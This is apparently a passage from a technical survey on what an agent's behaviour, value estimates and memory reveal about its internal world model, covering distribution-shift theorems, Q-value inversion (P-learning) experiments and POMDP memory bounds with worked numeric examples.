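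Suppose the factory records how much dust is in the storeroom, but dust affects neither the valves nor anything the robot observes. No shift in the amount of dust changes the best policy, so the theorem implies nothing about whether the robot keeps track of it.

An ancestor of the utility can affect it indirectly, through the robot's decision. An inspector's stamp on the box has no effect on the valve, but it influences the utility if the robot reads it before deciding. The robot should trust the stamp less after a shift that makes inspectors careless, and its choices can reveal how reliable the stamp normally is.

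"Almost all" excludes environments whose probabilities and utilities satisfy certain exact equations. For example, if the robot's utility is proportional to the valve's lifetime, and a change of supplier makes lifetimes more variable without changing their average, the supplier is an ancestor of the utility but doesn't affect its expected value, so the robot has no reason to respond to the change. The probability of drawing such an environment at random from any smooth distribution is zero.

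Exact exceptions are negligible, but environments close to them matter when the agent has some regret. If the supplier changed the average lifetime by a tiny amount, the environment would no longer be an exception, but the observer would have to divide by that amount to recover how often each supplier is used. The error could then be very large even for a small δ.

### Predicting an agent from a single environment

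*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer who has seen an agent in only one environment can predict about its behaviour after a distribution shift. The paper assumes that the agent chooses the best action according to an internal causal model, which correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the observed environment.

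In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure, Z, also affects the outcome. Z equals 1 for 40% of patients. Treatment 1 succeeds for all of these patients, and treatment 0 succeeds for half of them. Across all patients, treatment 1 succeeds for 60% and treatment 0 for 40%, so the AI prescribes treatment 1.

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that always sets Z to 1. Nobody has observed how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment with Z at 1, so treatment 1 could succeed for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for between 20% and 80%. In the AI's model, treatment 1's success rate could be anywhere from 40 percentage points below treatment 0's to 80 points above it, and all the models in this range are consistent with everything the observer has seen. Bellot and colleagues construct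 two such models, one in which treatment 1 is better and one in which treatment 0 is better.

The theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out an action after a shift. That condition depends largely on how common the shifted situation was before. With the same success rates among patients whose Z is 1, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two-thirds of patients had a Z of 1 before the shift. Good performance in one environment therefore constrains an agent's causal model somewhat, but it does so least for situations that the environment rarely produces.

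### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested their recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, a causal arrow between them in a random direction, two actions and a random utility function. In their analogy, a doctor prescribes pain relief to patients with two diseases that nobody can observe directly. If researchers can cure either disease and watch how the doctor's prescriptions change, they can learn how common the diseases are and which one causes the other.

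The procedure recovered the correct arrow in about 90% of environments when the regret limit was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions before any shift. Guessing would be right half the time. The errors in the probabilities seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

These results are much better than the worst case. In the valve example, 30% of the difference between the actions is a regret of 0.105, which allows estimates of P(X = 1) from 0.42 to 1. One reason may be that the simulated agents chose at random whenever both actions satisfied the regret limit. The range in which they could do this normally extends equally far on both sides of the true switch, so the mistakes largely cancel when the procedure averages over many values of q. A robot that always fitted the new valve when in doubt could have the same regret and produce a much less accurate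 model. With only two variables, there is also little opportunity for errors to build up along a chain.

### New goals and new environments

Richens and colleagues combine the causal theorem with their later result about goals and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals. Their argument uses two variables, X and Y, that change within the same time step.

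Suppose a robot works in a factory where, every morning, a pump's filter is either clogged or clear (X) and its motor is either hot or cool (Y). On 40% of mornings the filter is clogged and the motor is hot, on 40% the filter is clear and the motor is cool, on 10% only the filter is clogged, and on 10% only the motor is hot. These figures don't depend on the previous day or on anything the robot did. Clogged filters might overheat motors, or hot motors might bake dirt into filters. Both explanations give the same transition probabilities. Those probabilities are all the robot needs to plan optimally for any goal in this factory, so it can succeed without knowing which explanation is correct.

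Now a supplier delivers filters that never clog. The share of mornings with a hot motor falls from 50% to 20% if clogging causes the heat, but stays at 50% if the heat causes clogging. A robot can earn 1 for bringing coolant to a hot motor, or 0.3 for staying away, whatever the motor's temperature. It should stay away in the first case and bring coolant in the second, so it has to act on the correct causal direction to do well after the shift.

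The transition probabilities already contain some causal knowledge, because they include the effects of the agent's own actions on the next state. Richens and colleagues leave open exactly how much causal knowledge an agent needs to achieve many goals.

In this example, no number of records from the unchanged factory can show which of the two explanations is right, so without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can use them to guarantee low regret under shifts to both filters and motors. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adaptation. Data from a changed factory can solve it. If someone cools the motors and the filters then clog less often, heat must be a cause of clogging.

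### When decisions change the environment

The comparison between goals and shifts is incomplete because the 2024 theorem excludes decisions that affect the environment, and an agent pursuing a sequence of goals constantly makes such decisions. Richens and Everitt expected the theorem to extend to these decisions because they thought the restriction mostly simplified the proof.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 if a valve works at the end of the day. Fitting a new valve achieves this with probability 0.6, and repairing the old one with probability 0.3. A shift that breaks the valve afterwards with probability q reduces these to 0.6 × (1 − q) and 0.3 × (1 − q), so fitting remains the better action for every q below 1. A shift that swaps working and broken valves makes repairing the better action. Under any mixture of local interventions on the valve, the robot's choices reveal only which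 of the two original probabilities is higher.

This problem is solved if the robot has a third action with a known payment, such as declining the job for a guaranteed 0.25. The robot then switches from fitting to declining at q = 0.583, which reveals the 0.6. After a swap, repairing succeeds with probability 0.7, and the robot switches from repairing to declining at q = 0.643, which reveals the 0.3. Whether shifts determine the model can therefore depend on which other actions are available to the agent.

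Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that earlier results extend to decisions that affect the environment. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies and can also use causal facts the observer already has. They identify conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the whole model and work out optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. They also apply their results to sequential tasks in which the agent can't see the whole state.

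### How many questions are enough?

The theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's exact policy for each of infinitely many mixtures, but in practice the observer can test only a finite number. Richens and Everitt describe a procedure that draws values of q at random and counts how often the agent chooses each action. For the valve, it takes about 5,000 draws to estimate P(X = 1) with a standard error of 0.01. If the robot is optimal and deterministic, the observer can reach similar accuracy with only about seven questions by repeatedly halving the range of q.

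Halving is less reliable if the robot chooses at random. A single wrong answer can send the search to the wrong half, and random choices are most likely near the switch, where mistakes reduce the robot's performance least. If the robot chooses one action with probability 0.55, an observer needs to repeat the same question roughly 400 times to distinguish this from a coin toss.

Levine lists the general version as an open problem in his September 2026 survey. If each experiment returns one action sampled from the agent's policy, how many experiments does it take to determine the graph and all the conditional probabilities to within an error η, and how does that number depend on δ? He suggests starting with two-variable networks, for which one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour. Any solution will also have to restrict η, because regret leaves some uncertainty that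 no amount of data removes. In the valve example with δ = 0.02, an observer who only varies the share of cracked valves can't guarantee an error below about 0.05, however many of the robot's actions they sample.

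## How much of the world do an agent's rewards and value estimates pin down?

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, a goal is usually a reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent tries to maximise the total reward it collects over time. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. An observer of such an agent can see its policy and, in many systems, its estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

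### What one optimal policy reveals

Suppose a machine is either working or broken each morning, and the robot can service it with a press or a hammer. The robot earns 1 for each morning the machine works. The probability that the machine works the next morning depends on its current condition and the tool used, so this environment has four unknown probabilities. An observer who knows nothing about them treats all combinations of their values as equally likely.

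In each condition, the best policy uses the tool that is more likely to leave the machine working. If an optimal robot uses the press on a broken machine, the observer can rule out the half of the possible pairs of probabilities for which the hammer would be better. The robot's choice for a working machine rules out half of the remaining environments. This leaves a quarter of the possible environments, so the policy has revealed two bits of information.

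Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove the general version. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies that choose an action from the current state alone. Each is the only optimal policy in an equal share of the possible environments, so the optimal policy carries

log₂(|A|^|S|) = |S| log₂|A| bits.

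For 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46.4 bits.

To show that the shares are equal, Harwood and colleagues take any two policies and swap the effects of the two chosen actions in each state where the policies choose differently. This swap preserves volume and turns every environment in which the first policy is best into one in which the second is best. They must also show that ties are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing an environment in which the two policies differ in value.

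The result holds for discounted reward, average reward and, under a mild condition, total reward over a fixed number of steps. It also holds for every non-constant reward function that depends only on the state. A reward for reaching one state out of twenty therefore yields as many bits as a detailed score for all twenty. In almost every environment the agent can end up in any state, so a wrong choice in any of them reduces its reward.

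The number of bits depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Replacing the uniform distribution with any other that is symmetric across the actions leaves the number unchanged, but if the observer already knew that the press was the better tool, seeing the robot use it would give them no new information.

These 46.4 bits are consistent with the earlier theorem that an agent can be optimal on every one-step goal while any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1, because a policy can rank actions without bounding any probability. The possible pairs of success probabilities for the press and the hammer form a square. The robot's choice of the press rules out the half where the hammer is more likely to succeed, which leaves a triangle with half the area but the same width and height. The observer's average estimate for the press rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but its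 possible values still range from 0 to 1.

The robot's choice gives less information if some regret is allowed. Suppose only the next morning counts and the robot may lose up to a tenth of the best achievable probability. Its choice of the press then excludes 45% of the square, which gives 0.86 bits instead of 1. Harwood and colleagues leave open how quickly the number of bits falls with regret in general.

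### How many policies would a whole model take?

A simple count, which isn't in the paper, gives a lower limit on the number of reward functions needed to recover a complete model. Suppose an observer wants to estimate every transition probability to within 0.01 in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

For one state-action pair, the 20 probabilities sum to 1, so 19 of them are free. The possible values form a simplex with volume 1/19!. An estimate with an error of at most 0.01 covers no more than a box with sides of 0.02, whose volume is 0.02¹⁹. To cover the simplex, the observer needs at least

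(1/19!) / 0.02¹⁹ = 50¹⁹/19! ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁵

different estimates, which is 50.5 bits. The 100 state-action pairs together need about 5,048 bits. Since one policy supplies at most 46.4, the observer needs optimal policies for at least 109 reward functions.

The count assumes that the policies are deterministic and have no memory, that the observer sees nothing else, and that the estimate must be accurate in every environment. The count is the same whether the observer chooses the reward functions in advance or one at a time. Letting the estimate fail in half of the environments, by volume, would save only one bit. Prior knowledge helps much more, and the minimum falls to 39 reward functions if the observer knows which five states each action can lead to. Halving the permitted error adds one bit for each of the 1,900 free probabilities, or about 41 more reward functions.

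Even 109 policies may be far too few, because that number is enough only if each policy is completely unpredictable from the others. In the example of the press and the hammer, every reward function favours either a working machine or a broken one, and the optimal policy for a working machine is the reverse of the one for a broken machine. The optimal policies for all possible reward functions therefore provide only two bits of information, which leaves the four probabilities unknown. Policies can differ in more ways in larger environments, but, as with one-step goals, an observer can't be certain of any transition probability unless they can rule out an environment where all actions have the same effects.

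### Different worlds with the same values

An agent's estimates of value can be far more informative than its choices, since each estimate is a real number and a choice only picks one of a few actions. Many reinforcement learning agents learn Q-values. Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For a goal g, the Bellman equation relates this number to the transition probabilities:

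Q_g(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × M_g(s'), summed over next states s',

where M_g(s') is the reward in s' plus γ times the value of continuing from there. M_g(s') is thus what arriving in s' is worth.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, put the equations for all goals together as

MP = Q.

Here M is a table with one row for each goal and one column for each state, P lists the probabilities for one state-action pair, and Q lists that pair's values for the different goals. An observer who knows the agent's Q-values and policy, the reward functions, and γ can calculate M, which leaves P as the only unknown.

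Suppose fitting a valve ends the job and can leave the valve cracked, loose or seated, with these outcomes worth 0, 0.5 and 1. The robot's Q-value of 0.5 for fitting the valve is correct if the valve always ends up loose, with P = (0, 1, 0), and also if it is equally likely to crack or to seat, with P = (0.5, 0, 0.5). The two models differ by (0.5, −1, 0.5), whose dot product with the values (0, 0.5, 1) is zero. Such directions form the null space of M, and changing P along any of them leaves every Q-value the same.

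A second goal can distinguish the models. If a loose valve is worth 1 and the other outcomes 0, the Q-value is 1 in the first model and 0 in the second. But a second goal with values (0.2, 0.6, 1) would not distinguish them, because its values are the first goal's multiplied by 0.8, plus 0.2. Both models would give a Q-value of 0.6.

Models like these two are value equivalent. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues introduced the term in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a specified set of policies and a specified set of functions on states. A Bellman update is one round of the calculation above, with any function on states in place of the continuation value. Grimm and colleagues wanted to make model learning easier by letting a designer choose the simplest of several models that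 give the same updates for everything an agent will calculate. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the result as a model that can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

An observer can recover the true environment only if the set of equivalent models shrinks to one. Grimm and colleagues show that adding a policy or function can remove models from this set but never add them, and that a function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones removes none. If the policies cover all five actions in an environment with 20 states, the set has at most 100 × (20 − k) dimensions after k independent functions, so 20 independent functions leave only the true model.

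#### Turning the calculation round

Q-learning, the standard method for learning Q-values, keeps the environment fixed and adjusts the values until they satisfy the Bellman equation. Letcher and colleagues do the reverse in a method they call P-learning, which keeps the values fixed and adjusts a guess about the transition probabilities. For a finite environment, they prove that a starting guess P₀ ends up at

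M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀,

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. The first term is what the Q-values determine. The second is the part of the starting guess that lies in the null space, which P-learning never changes.

With only the first valve goal, a guess of one third for each outcome already gives a Q-value of 0.5, so P-learning leaves it unchanged. P-learning changes a guess of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4, 0.3), which satisfies the equation but sums to 1.3. Letcher and colleagues therefore also give a version that moves the estimate back to valid probabilities after each step.

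### How many goals are enough?

Letcher and colleagues prove several conditions under which exact Q-values leave only one possible model.

| Environment | Goals that are enough if the Q-values are exact |
|---|---|
| Finite and deterministic | One, for almost any reward function |
| Finite, with at most N possible next states for each action | N − 1 if the observer knows which states they are, 2N − 1 if not, for almost any reward functions |
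| Any finite environment | As many as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous and deterministic | Target regions that cover the whole state space and a margin around it |
| Continuous and random | The same covering, or bell-shaped rewards centred throughout some small region, if the agent follows one policy for all goals |

The valve has three possible outcomes, so two goals are enough. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions requires 20 goals in general, or 4 if the observer knows which five states each action can lead to. The corresponding lower limits for optimal policies were 109 and 39.

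In a deterministic environment, each action leads to one state, so the observer only has to find the state whose value in M matches the Q-value. If fitting a valve always has the same result, a Q-value of 0.5 means the valve ends up loose. This works when no two states have the same value, which is true for almost every reward function but not for some common ones. In a maze with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, a state's value depends only on its distance from the exit, so the observer can't use Q-values to tell apart two equally distant squares. Letcher and colleagues suggest adding small random noise to the rewards, which almost surely breaks every tie.

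For random environments, a natural choice is one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 in that state and 0 in all others. This set fails only in exceptional cases. Letcher and colleagues construct an environment with three states and three actions in which it fails only when the discount factor γ is exactly 1/√2.

Other kinds of data cannot always substitute for more goals. Letcher and colleagues show that in environments with four or more states, Q-values for a single reward function can fail to identify the world model, even when they cover many policies and discount factors. Suppose that each valve stays cracked, loose or seated forever and earns 0, 0.5 or 1 on every later day. Increasing the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the value of each outcome by five, but a loose valve is still worth half as much as a seated one. No policy can change what happens to the valve afterwards,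 so varying the policy or γ leaves the same models indistinguishable.

When states are continuous, like the position and speed of a car, there are infinitely many of them, and counting goals is no longer enough. Letcher and colleagues consider target regions, each containing every state within a distance σ of a central point, and end the task when the agent arrives. For any two different states, some target region contains one but not the other. Arriving at the state inside the region is worth 1, while arriving at the one outside is worth at most γ, because the agent still needs at least one more step to reach the region. So in a deterministic environment, you can tell from the Q-values which of the two states an action leads to.

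Bell-shaped (Gaussian) rewards are never exactly zero, so goals in one small region contain some information about states everywhere. In a deterministic environment with d dimensions, 2d + 1 such goals can be enough, if the agent uses one policy for all of them and its values vary smoothly enough. But this theorem assumes exact Q-values. At a distance of five standard deviations, a bell-shaped reward is about 0.000004, so a tiny error in the Q-values could hide that information.

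### How errors in the values affect the model

Letcher and colleagues also prove bounds for approximate values in finite environments. Let ε be the largest total error in the Q-values for any state-action pair, where the total is taken over all goals.

In a deterministic environment, the observer either identifies the next state or picks the wrong one. If Δ is the smallest gap between the values of two states, again added up over the goals, the observer recovers every transition exactly when

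ε < Δ / (2(1 + γ|A|)).

The printed theorem multiplies by 1 + γ|A| instead of dividing by it, but the proof gives the formula above. The printed version would also contradict the theorem's own statement that every method can fail once ε reaches Δ/2. Suppose someone adds noise to the maze's rewards, and the two squares with the closest values then differ by 0.01. With γ = 0.95 and five actions, the Q-values must be accurate to within 0.0009 to guarantee recovery. A little noise makes the model unique in theory, but the agent may have to learn its values very precisely for the noise to help.

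In a random environment, the errors in the estimated probabilities for one state-action pair add up to at most

‖M⁺‖₁ × (1 + γ|A|) × ε.

The factor ‖M⁺‖₁ measures how much solving the equations can magnify an error, and it depends on how different the goals are. For the valve, the second goal gave a loose valve a value of 1 and the other outcomes 0, so an error of 0.001 in its Q-value changes the estimated probability of a loose valve by 0.001. If the second goal's values were instead (0, 0.51, 1), almost the same as the first goal's, the two Q-values would differ by only 0.01 times the probability of a loose valve. Errors of 0.001 in each, in opposite directions, would then shift the estimate by 0.2. Both pairs of goals determine the model exactly when the Q-values are exact, but the second pair is 200 times as sensitive to these errors. The bound resembles the one for distribution shifts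 in this respect, but here the observer can calculate the magnifying factor from the agent's own Q-values.

The bound is simpler if the agent follows one policy for all goals and has one goal for each state. The total error is then at most 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below 1/2, or 0.041 when ε is 0.01. But with 20 goals, an ε of 0.01 allows an average error of only 0.0005 per goal. Letcher and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a total error below (1 + γ)ε/2, so in general the error can't shrink faster than linearly with ε.

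None of these bounds involves regret. An agent can have zero regret and very inaccurate Q-values, because its choices depend only on which action has the highest estimated value. If the true values of two actions are 0.5 and 0.4 and the agent estimates them as 0.9 and 0.8, it still makes the right choice. So these results show what follows if an agent's value estimates are accurate. Unlike the goal and shift theorems, they don't show what competence requires, because good performance alone doesn't guarantee accurate estimates.

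### Extracting models from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents trained without an explicit model, whereas the agents Richens and colleagues tested all planned with one. Their first environment was FourRooms, a grid of four connected rooms, in three versions. When moves were deterministic, one goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly. When wind could blow the agent off course, four goals were enough, and when the agent could be teleported, twenty were. The number of goals needed rises with the number of places a move can lead to, as the theory predicts.

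#### Reacher

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints, whose state consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The agents learned to bring the fingertip to four points, each at a distance of 1 from the shoulder, and received a reward only within 0.2 of the target. The target regions cover about 4% of the area the fingertip can reach and do not restrict velocity. The theorem for continuous environments requires goals that cover far more of the state space than these do.

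The Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 (0 is perfect), but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012.

A likely explanation is that the recovered model depends on whether the Q-values are consistent with one another, and they can be consistent without being correct. Q-learning adjusts the value of each action towards the reward that follows plus γ times the agent's own estimate for the next state. This brings Q closer to MP for the true P, even while the estimates are wrong. In a finite environment with enough goals, the error of the recovered model is exactly

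P̂ − P = M⁺(Q − MP),

so it depends on the remaining mismatch, Q − MP. If γ is 0.99, a mismatch of 0.005 at every step can add up to an error of 0.5 in the Q-values. The published bounds use the error in the values, so they can be much too pessimistic for an agent trained in this way.

The number of goals is also less surprising given that a next state in Reacher consists of four numbers and four goals give four equations. These equations can be enough to narrow the next state down to a few isolated possibilities, though not necessarily to one. They involve velocity as well as position because the arm's velocity affects how soon it will reach a target.

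Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals that the original agents had never practised:

- move the fingertip to a point twice as far out as the training targets;
- bring the two joints to particular angles;
- reach an angular velocity of 2 at both joints.

When they ran these policies in the real simulator, all three performed almost optimally. They note that no weighted sum of the original Q-values could have solved the second or third task, so the new policies weren't just recombinations of what the agents had already learned.

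This is better evidence than the small prediction error. A simulated arm moves only slightly in one step, so a model that predicted no movement, which would be useless for planning, might also have a small error, depending on how one normalises it.

The researchers also varied the depth and width of the agents' neural networks, with ten training runs for each size. Networks that earned more reward on the training goals contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error (95% confidence interval −0.99 to −0.95). Reward on the training goals also correlated, at 0.95, with how well policies trained inside the extracted models performed on the unseen goals.

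These correlations fit the idea that better agents encode better models, but they don't show that better performance requires a better model. Larger networks could improve performance and the model independently. A rank correlation also depends only on the order of the results, so it doesn't measure how fast the model's error falls as performance improves.

#### MountainCar

In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to reach four evenly spaced positions and extracted a model with a normalised error of 0.0067. Planning inside this model again worked on new tasks. In one, the car had to reach the top without exceeding a speed of 0.05, although the fastest route uses speeds of at least 0.06. In another, it had to take the shortest path to whichever of two positions was nearer.

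Letcher and colleagues then trained a second agent on four target velocities instead of positions. Its extracted model had an error of 0.0072 compared with the true dynamics, but it differed from the first agent's model by only 0.00017, 42 times less. They conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. They propose, as a hypothesis for future work, that a few goals about some variables tend to produce an accurate model of all the variables that affect them.

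The two models may also agree closely because the extraction introduced some of the same errors into both. They share most of their errors, and these are unlikely to come from the goals, which were different. Where the Q-values leave the dynamics undetermined, P-learning in a finite environment keeps its starting guess. In MountainCar, the neural network that represents the model may also fill such gaps in the same way for both agents. Repeating the extraction from several different starting guesses would help to separate the two explanations, since anything the Q-values determine should come out the same each time.

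## What must an agent track when it cannot see the whole state?

Most of the theorems about goals assume that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but real agents rarely do. When the robot comes back to a valve it fitted an hour ago, it can see the casing but not whether the valve inside has locked.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that cannot see the whole state. It extends a controlled Markov process with a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent receives only the observations. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) explains that the latest observation is generally not enough to predict the future or choose the best action, so the agent's history of observations and actions also matters.

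Suppose 20 out of every 30 fittings lock the valve. The robot hears a click after 18 of these 20, and after 2 of the 10 that fail. The valve is therefore locked after 18 of the 20 clicks, a probability of 0.9, and after 2 of the 10 silences, a probability of 0.2. The agent's belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given its history. An agent that knows its belief state can do as well as one that remembers its whole history. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes memory as an approximation to the belief state and concludes that memory is "a theoretical necessity". But as with world models, showing that a belief state is sufficient doesn't show that it is necessary.

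### Where the fully observed proof breaks

The diagnostic goals work because each alternative's best chance of success depends on a single transition probability. Nayebi points out that this fails when several hidden states look the same, because the chance of success is then a mixture over all of them. Suppose the robot receives one of two identical-looking types of valve at random, and one type seats with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.3. If the threshold orders concern ten attempts with the same valve, a perfect robot switches from lamp to horn at k = 6, so the observer estimates 0.6, which is wrong for both types.

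Different hidden dynamics can also produce the same observations. Suppose two factories each have a machine with a green light. In the first, a part inside the machine is tight with probability 0.7 each morning, independently of the day before, and the light is green when the part is tight. In the second, the part alternates between tight and loose, and the light comes on at random with probability 0.7 each morning, regardless of the part. A tight part stays tight overnight with probability 0.7 in the first factory and never in the second. Yet in both, the robot sees a green light on a random 70% of mornings, so it cannot tell by watching which factory it is in.

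### Goals about hidden states

Cifuentes nevertheless proves that an observer can recover the true transition probabilities, with the same error bound as for fully observed agents that choose at random. The goals still refer to the true states, so an order may require the part to stay tight on at most three of ten occasions, even though the robot can't see the part.

The proof has to show that the best chance of success is still the binomial one. In the fully observed version, the robot returns to its starting position by choosing each step based on where it is. When states are hidden, it may be unable to do this. In Cifuentes's example, two places look the same, but reaching the exit requires a different action in each. A robot without memory that always responds to the same view in the same way never gets out, while one that acts at random eventually does.

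Cifuentes therefore uses the strategy described earlier, in which the robot acts at random after its first action. Random actions ignore the observations, so the calculation doesn't need the observation probabilities, and the robot's chance of success is as high as a robot with full sight could achieve.

In the example of the two factories, a competent robot must therefore bet differently in each, although it cannot tell them apart from what it observes. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and notes that an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing that it has. The theorem does not specify how an agent could become this competent. A designer who had looked inside the machine could have supplied the right answers, or a training process could have rewarded the robot according to the hidden state, so that the rewards contained information about the part.

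The theorem fails once goals refer only to observations, because the same policies are then optimal in both factories. If every state looks the same, as in a completely dark building, whether the robot meets such a goal depends only on its own actions, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover when the observations carry some information.

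Goyal and Yadav recover a model of the observations instead of the hidden states. They assume that the environment resets at the end of each episode, so an observer can recreate a history and question the agent about it repeatedly. Recreating a history exactly can take a very long time, since a sequence of ten observations, each with probability 1/2, recurs in only about one episode in a thousand. Goyal and Yadav show that accepting any history that leads to roughly the same belief state adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

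### Tests instead of states

Nayebi also replaces hidden states with predictions. A test is a fixed sequence of actions plus the observations that count as success, such as "turn on the water, and the pipe stays dry". If locked valves never leak and unlocked ones always do, this test succeeds with probability 0.9 after a click and 0.2 after silence. The predictive state consists of the success probabilities for a whole set of tests. The two factories with the green light have the same predictive state, so the robot doesn't need to tell them apart for any test.

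To turn a test into a goal, the robot bets for or against the test's success before the fixed actions are carried out, and it achieves the goal if its bet was right. Its regret is measured against the best bet someone could make knowing the same history. The robot chooses its bets using only its memory, which is whatever it retains of that history. If it merges two histories, meaning that both leave it in the same memory state, it must bet the same way after both.

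Nayebi's theorem on memory considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. A test separates a pair clearly if its probability of success is at least 1/2 + γ after one history and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. Let q be the chance that a randomly drawn pair shares a memory state and that a randomly drawn test separates it clearly. If δ̄ is the average regret over these pairs and tests, then

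δ̄ ≥ q × c/2, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

Equivalently, q is at most 2δ̄/c. The constant c is the one in Nayebi's bound for fully observed agents and comes from the same relation between regret and wrong bets.

To prove this, suppose the robot has merged two histories and bets on success with probability b. It bets wrongly with probability 1 − b after the history where success is likely, and with probability b after the other. Averaged over the two histories, it therefore bets wrongly half the time, whatever b is. Each wrong bet on a clear test has a regret of at least c, so the average regret is at least c/2.

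For the water test, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, so γ is 0.3 and c is 0.75. A robot that forgets whether it heard a click has an average regret of at least 0.375 on this test. It can reach this minimum by always betting that the pipe stays dry. That bet is optimal after a click, but after silence it succeeds with probability 0.2, while the opposite bet would succeed with probability 0.8.

How much the robot must remember depends on how often it has to bet on the water. Suppose that every pair consists of a history with a click and a silent one, and that one bet in ten is about the water. With an average regret of 0.01, the robot can merge the two histories in at most 27% of the pairs. If only one bet in a hundred is about the water, forgetting every click adds less than 0.004 to the average regret, so the theorem allows it.

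Nayebi draws a related conclusion for tests that fall into separate blocks. If a block supplies a share p of the tests, the limit on merging for that block is 2δ̄/(pc), so a block with 5% of the tests has a limit 20 times looser than if it supplied all of them. He calls this result "informational modularity", but it shows only that memory must preserve the distinctions each block tests, which a single undivided memory could do.

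Fixing the actions in advance matters to the argument. A real robot might tug the valve before turning on the water and find out again whether it was locked. It could then forget the click and lose only the time the tug took. Nayebi's tests rule this out by making the robot bet before anything further happens. He argues that the bet loses no generality, since any agent can commit privately to one of two plans before acting. But an agent that can look again before committing needs to remember less, which is close to Brooks's old argument that an agent can use the world in place of a model.

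### How finely must memory distinguish?

The bets so far are at even odds, so the robot only has to decide whether success is more likely than failure. If the pipe stayed dry with probability 0.9 after one sound and 0.6 after another, the best bet would be "dry" both times. A robot could merge these histories with no regret on this test, even though a leak is four times as likely after the second sound.

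More tests don't always solve the problem. Nayebi constructs two POMDPs in which the best answer to every possible fair bet is the same, but the probabilities differ. In a version for the robot, the valves in a sealed crate are either all good, with probability r above 1/2, or all bad. Any prediction about the valves comes true with probability 0, 1 − r, r or 1. The best rule is to bet on a prediction if it would be true when all the valves are good, and against it otherwise. This rule is the same for r = 0.51 and r = 0.99.

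In the fully observed case, repeated attempts could measure a transition probability because they were independent. Here, the crate's hidden state determines the outcome of every attempt, so testing ten valves gives no more information about r than testing one.

Nayebi's remedy is to let the robot bet on either the test or a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, like the wheel in the earlier example of one-step goals. With K evenly spaced values of λ, the observer estimates a test's probability as the average probability with which the robot chooses the test. The mean squared error is at most

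2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where δ̄ is now the average regret over histories, tests and lotteries. For a perfect robot and ten lotteries, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. With a regret of 0.01, the limit is 0.15, and even a hundred lotteries reduce it only to 0.14.

The error due to regret is of order √δ̄, whereas Nayebi's bound for fully observed agents is linear in δ̄. An example shows that the square root isn't just the result of a loose proof. If the true probability is 0.9 and the robot estimates it as 0.8, the robot chooses wrongly only when λ is between the two, and the wrong choice then adds little regret. Its average regret is about 0.006. At that regret, the bound on the error is 0.105, close to the actual error of 0.1.

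The same inequality limits merging. Two merged histories must share one estimate, so if their true probabilities differ by d, the average regret is at least about d²/8 when the lotteries are closely spaced. The table applies this to three sounds, after which the pipe stays dry with probability 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2. It gives the lowest possible average regret for fair bets and a lower bound on average regret for lotteries.

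| Histories the robot merges | Fair bets on the water test | Closely spaced lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Firm click (0.9) and faint click (0.6) | 0 | at least 0.011 |
| Faint click (0.6) and silence (0.2) | 0.167 | at least 0.020 |
| Firm click (0.9) and silence (0.2) | 0.375 | at least 0.061 |

With fair bets, the robot need only remember whether each probability is above or below 1/2. With lotteries, a robot whose regret on this test is δ̄ cannot merge histories whose probabilities differ by more than about √(8δ̄), which is 0.28 for a regret of 0.01. Longer tests can distinguish more histories. For example, if a faint click meant that a valve would hold today but leak within a week, only a test that ran the water for a week would reveal the leak. These limits apply only to merging, so an agent may always remember more than the tests require.

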